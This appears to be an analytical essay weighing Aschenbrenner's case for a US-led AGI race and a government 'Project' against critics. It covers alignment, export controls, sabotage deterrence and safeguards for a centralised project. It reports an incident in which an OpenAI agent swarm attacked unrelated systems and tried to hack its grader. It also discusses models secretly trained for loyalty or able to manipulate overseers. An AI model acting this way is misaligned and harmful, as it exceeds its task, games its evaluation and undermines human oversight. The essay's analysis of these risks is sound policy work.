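A lead would improve safety only if someone can use the time to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what their developers intend. Aschenbrenner thinks it is solvable. The main method in 2024 was to train a model on people's judgements of its answers, and he expects this to fail once models do work that people cannot judge. He would use several imperfect methods to align AI systems slightly smarter than people, and then use those systems to do the research needed to align the next ones.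 He admits that muddling through is "in some sense a terrible plan", but thinks there may be no other.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could be near and that the labs were not taking the risks seriously. But he thinks that building it with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever country did it.

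Bensinger also thinks the plan requires too much to go right. It needs several scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that has moved slowly, and a government bureaucracy that makes no serious mistakes. He compares this to opening a combination lock with thirty digits. He argues that a ban would only require governments to agree on a yes-or-no question, as they often do. He understates the difficulty, since a ban would have to hold in every capable country for decades, and Aschenbrenner's argument about cheating applies fully to it.

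They disagree mainly about how likely alignment is to fail. Someone who puts the chance at a few per cent can see a Chinese victory as the greater danger, while someone who thinks failure is likely will think it hardly matters who wins.

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety group at MIT, makes a similar case in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues mainly against Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He writes that both sides lose if either finishes, because AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

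Tegmark proposes that each country allow "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals. Each country would forbid AGI until its developers can give numerical safety guarantees, as the makers of nuclear reactors must. He expects the US and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, and later to press other countries to follow. But it has become harder to say what counts as a tool, because the coding agents that companies sell as tools now also do much of the labs' research work.

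*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how OpenAI lost control of a swarm of its agents in 2026. The agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The attack, known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He says other companies, including his own, have had similar but less severe incidents.

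The incident shows that two years after Aschenbrenner wrote optimistically about alignment, a leading company had not solved it even for much weaker systems than those he has in mind. If Amodei is right that more capable agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, the risk will grow as models improve unless alignment improves too. The incident does not show that alignment is unsolvable.

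### Whether declaring a race shrinks the lead

The critics' other main claim is that talk of a race helps to start one. *Against Aschenbrenner* relies on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity, from atomic energy to the loss of biodiversity. Joint action tended to fail when the great powers saw the danger mainly as a matter of national security. It was more successful on the ozone hole and biological weapons. But ten cases are not enough to show that the security framing caused the failures. Governments may frame a technology as a security matter because it makes a good weapon, and its military value could itself make them less willing to cooperate. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer did not make good weapons.

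The essay also argues that a government that has mobilised for a race would find it hard to slow down, even with a large lead. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and in the Cold War Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because he needs the same government to race first and pause later. The essay also suggested that without the fear of losing a race, AGI might be too expensive for anyone to build soon. That now looks less plausible, because companies have since spent enormous sums on it for commercial reasons.

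The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took much the same view as Aschenbrenner and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz himself thought the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one priority among many and cared mostly about specific applications. He thought the party wanted China to lead in AI and gain economic and military strength from it, which he distinguished from seeking world domination.

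This evidence weakens the commission's case more than Aschenbrenner's. In 2024 he predicted that China would start racing once AI was visibly transforming the economy, regardless of what Americans said, but he did not claim that it had already started. China's restraint in early 2025 fits that forecast as well as it fits the critics' view. If Beijing begins an all-out effort, it will be hard to tell whether American rhetoric or AI progress caused it.

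China's government watches what American AI companies say. On a Saturday in September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development and urging Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry had condemned it by the following Monday, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The reaction suggests that Beijing will treat a proposal to slow down as a competitive move if it comes with a demand to hold China back, but it does not show that China has joined a race to superintelligence.

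### Export controls and talks in 2026

Export controls are the part of Aschenbrenner's strategy most compatible with caution, because they can extend a US lead without speeding up American AI development. He praised the American controls on chips as "incredibly prescient" and expected security policy to tighten as AI improved. Dubach counts the looser controls and commercial deals that followed among the developments Aschenbrenner did not foresee. Amodei wants much stricter controls, including action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been on the opposite side all year.

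Observers disagree about how large the lead is. In June 2026 Prodan described the two countries as tied. In July Anthropic warned that the gap was closing quickly, though it was also arguing for tighter controls at the time. In December Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, assumed that American companies' closed models had a large lead. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the length of the lead, because a lead of less than six months would be too short for the pause he has in mind.

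The two governments have begun to talk about AI. Concern about catastrophic risks put it at the top of the agenda ahead of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House then took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

A hotline doesn't limit anyone's research, so neither side has much reason to cheat on it, and it is weak evidence about whether a treaty would hold. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world and that efforts on the required scale have precedents, though it is fairly pessimistic overall. Time is also short, and Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot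 keep up with the pace of AI.

### Whether leaders slow down

Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that whoever is ahead will give up part of the lead when safety requires it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is his own account of his company. Losing ground to another American firm is also a smaller sacrifice than stopping for six months in a race with China.

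Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful AI. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That extra time is close to the lead Aschenbrenner asks for. Amodei hopes to gain it without losing ground to China, by having companies in democracies slow down together while export controls hold China back.

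Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, and Parekh reports that Anthropic already has a 14-day version in force internally.

Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, but notes that Amodei is calling for restraint while running the company that is winning. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's request to Congress has met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

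A lead over China would not end the competition between American companies. An American company that stops for six months may lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one catches up. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need the government's support. Aschenbrenner would go further and combine the leading labs' work in a single government-led project.

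## Whether the US government should run the effort

Aschenbrenner compares The Project to the Manhattan Project, but private companies would have a much larger role in the arrangement he describes. In *The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, much as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. The labs, the big cloud-computing companies and the government might form a joint venture that deals with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Researchers would not have to become government employees, though a few hundred of them would move to a secure site. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

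In a footnote, Aschenbrenner calls this arrangement "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to hold a finished one. He also wants more oversight than there was in the 1940s, when even the vice president did not know about the atomic bomb. He suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials.

Aschenbrenner would include American allies, on the model of the Quebec Agreement, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and the NATO countries would contribute their industry. Aschenbrenner hopes these allies would also act as a check on how the US uses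 superintelligence. After the most dangerous period, companies would develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

### Why he doesn't trust the labs to do it alone

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone may be reason enough for a government project. *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, says that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind, perhaps the most secure of the labs, put itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives some chance of keeping out the most capable states. A security expert estimated that China could probably steal an AGI's weights if it made the theft its top priority, even after an all-out private effort to protect them. In the expert's view, only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%.

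The government can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the National Security Agency's knowledge of foreign hackers. Aschenbrenner wants data centres with no connection to outside networks and as much protection as a military base. Researchers would work under constant monitoring, and nobody could run code without approval from several people. He accepts that this would slow research, but he would rather American labs work at 90% of their speed and keep their lead than work at full speed while China copies everything.

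The slowdown could be much larger than that. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that AI companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, but warns that security strong enough to do so would greatly slow both safety research and AI development.

Secret algorithms are also harder to protect than weights. RAND, a research organisation, points out that a lab can keep its weights in one place, while knowledge of algorithms is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could isolate and watch them. Even if a government restricted who learns these secrets, researchers would still remember the ones they already know.

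Government control would not make the hardware safe either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing supply chains could bring Chinese sabotage devices into its data centres. Making the components in the US would take years, and most AI chips are fabricated in Taiwan. The report still supports going ahead, with safeguards that involve hard trade-offs.

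Aschenbrenner also doesn't want a chief executive to command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. By that stage AI would do most of a lab's work, so a chief executive who wanted to overthrow the government would not need employees to cooperate. The US military could already seize power, but he argues that laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept it in check. By contrast, he says the labs' governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, only for him to return within days.

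During the intelligence explosion, someone would also have to make hard safety decisions quickly. Aschenbrenner imagines a case in which tests of a model give ambiguous results and a three-month delay might resolve them, but spies report that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion. He thinks regulation is too slow for such a choice and competing companies might ignore the danger. Afterwards, the government would have to stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to build new weapons. He isn't confident that a government project would handle all this competently, but he thinks it has a better chance than a startup.

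### Whether the government is bound to take over

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast that the government will take charge whether or not anyone wants it to. He expects it to act late and then suddenly, as it did in early 2020, when within weeks Congress went from doing little about Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP. The Manhattan Project also began slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not start until December 1941.

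Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take over, but that doesn't mean it should, and he says himself that The Project could go badly. If his prediction is right, the useful question is how to do it well. He thinks an earlier start would be better because officials would have time to secure the labs and learn how to run the merged one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this reasoning but denies that a single project is inevitable. An early start could also do harm if it sped up the race with China before anyone had improved security.

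Aschenbrenner's premises alone don't make a government-run project inevitable. Electricity spread quickly and every modern army depends on it, yet the US never ran its development as a secret military programme. Steel, computing and the internet also remained largely private. Governments usually protect the last few steps of making a weapon, such as the design of a bomber, and buy the rest from an open industry. If AI works like electricity, an army can buy it from a company and keep secret only the data and tools it adds.

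Aschenbrenner has a good answer to this comparison. Anyone who stole an automated AI researcher could immediately use it to improve AI, so the model itself would need protection, as enriched uranium does. This supports having the government guard the weights, but it doesn't show that the labs must merge.

Forethought's researchers expect the government to be heavily involved, but they think it could work through contracts and partnerships with several companies. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but two can still make money if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to build. Antitrust law also discourages a monopoly. Aschenbrenner's own comparison with defence contractors supports their view, since Boeing and Lockheed Martin compete for government work.

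### One project or several

Merging the labs would end the race between American companies, which might otherwise cut corners on safety. Forethought's researchers think this benefit could be smaller than it looks, because regulation might also restrain the companies, and competition gives them reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research.

A government-run project could help or hurt the US in its race with China. Pooling the companies' chips would speed up American progress, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might respond by merging its own labs.

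If the government merged the labs into one project, spies would have fewer systems to attack, and the project could spend more on defending them. But spies would also try harder to get in, and might start sooner. Forethought's researchers think the government could instead provide or require strong security at several labs. This may be too optimistic, because if several labs have models of similar ability, a thief only needs to get into the least secure one.

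Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single project would do more harm than good by concentrating power. Rival labs have the expertise to expose a model that its makers have secretly trained to be loyal to them. Competition also forces labs to sell their most advanced systems. A single project would face neither pressure, and it would be closer to the president. The government could require it to share its models and submit to outside checks, but those requirements would be easier to remove than competition among several labs.

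In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) share the worry that if superintelligence can defeat any foreign army, the few people who control it will also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the US. Aschenbrenner would reply that American institutions already control an army that could seize power.

But those institutions depend on people who can refuse an order, and AI could replace those people. Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator could program robot soldiers and police to be perfectly obedient, which would remove the risk of a coup or a popular revolt. A US president who commanded such forces could program them the same way. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a superintelligent system would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. They doubt that anyone could work out such principles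 in a secret race.

Either arrangement could be designed to spread power more widely. Forethought's researchers suggest that a single project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then give many companies access to models close to its best. If there were several labs, the government could make the leading lab sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. However, selling the weights would give thieves more places to steal them from.

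### The risk of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on the danger of a first strike. They expect any superpower falling behind to threaten to sabotage its rival's AI projects, with anything from hacking to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea against its critics.

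Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives for a first strike, and he concedes in a footnote that AI clusters would be a target. He wants the government involved partly to defend the data centres. This is a reasonable reply to people who would leave superintelligence to private companies, because a rival would have the same reason to attack a company's cluster. But it is not a reply to Hendrycks and his co-authors, whose argument applies to any bid for dominance, whether a government or a company runs it.

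Katzke and Futerman argue that the security Aschenbrenner wants would reduce the risk of Chinese theft but increase the risk of a Chinese attack. China could keep up by stealing The Project's secrets, but if it couldn't steal them, it might decide to attack. Gathering everything at a few secure sites would also make The Project easier to destroy.

They argue that the US and China could still avoid a race. In their model, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. So a country does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine.

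That conclusion depends on the low score for racing alone, which reflects the risks of war, losing control of the AI and losing democracy at home. A government that expected to avoid all three might value winning alone at more than 10, and would then race regardless of what its rival did. Aschenbrenner thinks governments will find the prize too tempting to resist, while Katzke and Futerman think a government that understood the dangers would resist it.

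### What a careful version would need

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should run AGI development, but proposes ways to make such a project less dangerous. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to block the training or use of a model. The project's technical staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to go on at several points:

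- before the initial training of a model, and again before the further training that shapes its behaviour;
- before researchers in the project used it for their work;
- before anyone gave it access to more data, computers or other systems.

Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately. The order would go through a designated colleague who had no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Employees could also challenge safety decisions anonymously through a representative, which Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from the regulation of nuclear power.

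One advantage of a single project is that it could apply the same limits to all the leading work. Anthropic's safety policy allows the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer is getting ahead, but a single project would have no American rival. Hastings-Woodhouse still expects pauses, because developers may be able to train very advanced models before they can show that those models are safe. She therefore wants a separate team to develop ways of checking whether other countries obey a treaty, so that the US could slow down without trusting China.

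These safeguards would be hard to keep in the wartime conditions Aschenbrenner expects. The board's veto would matter only if the president and Congress respected it when they feared China was catching up. Hastings-Woodhouse also leaves concentration of power out of her proposal, although Forethought's researchers consider it the main reason not to have a single project.

### What Washington has done since 2024

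In November 2024, five months after the essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new Manhattan Project. This was its top recommendation to Congress that year, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Katzke and Futerman wrote the following month that the idea had not yet had much influence on policy. In January 2025 the government instead revoked the order requiring companies that trained the largest models to share their safety test results, according to Hastings-Woodhouse.

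President Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 invoked the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI and the Department of Energy's laboratories to speed up science. It did not merge the AI companies or put the government in charge of building superintelligence.

The Pentagon came closer to taking control in early 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and officials talked of invoking the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the act lets the president control the supply of essential goods and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The president could perhaps use it to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a leading model, though lawyers might contest this. The dispute also illustrates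 Forethought's concern, because a company inside a merged, government-led project would find it much harder to refuse such uses.

Trump raised the possibility of partial government ownership of AI companies in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. On 29 September he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of "the era of super intelligence". The White House also announced an accord with the industry that day. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

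Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, as Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports. Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that the national-security state would become involved. But the leading labs are still separate companies in December 2026, and most of his deadlines have not passed:

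| Forecast in June 2024 | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American labs leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | Mid-2026 | Passed, but a theft could remain secret |
| Washington seriously considers an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026/27 | Not yet passed |
| The Project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet passed |
| The intelligence explosion is under way | 2028/29 | Not yet passed |
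| Superintelligence exists | 2030 | Not yet passed |

Aschenbrenner predicts a government project only "in some form", so he could claim to be right if the labs signed large defence contracts. A merger of the labs, or trillions of dollars from Congress, would confirm his prediction much more clearly. The Project could also meet his deadline and still come too late for its main purpose. He wrote in 2024 that securing model weights against a state would probably take many years of preparation, and he now expects AI to take over almost all of Anthropic's research sooner than that.
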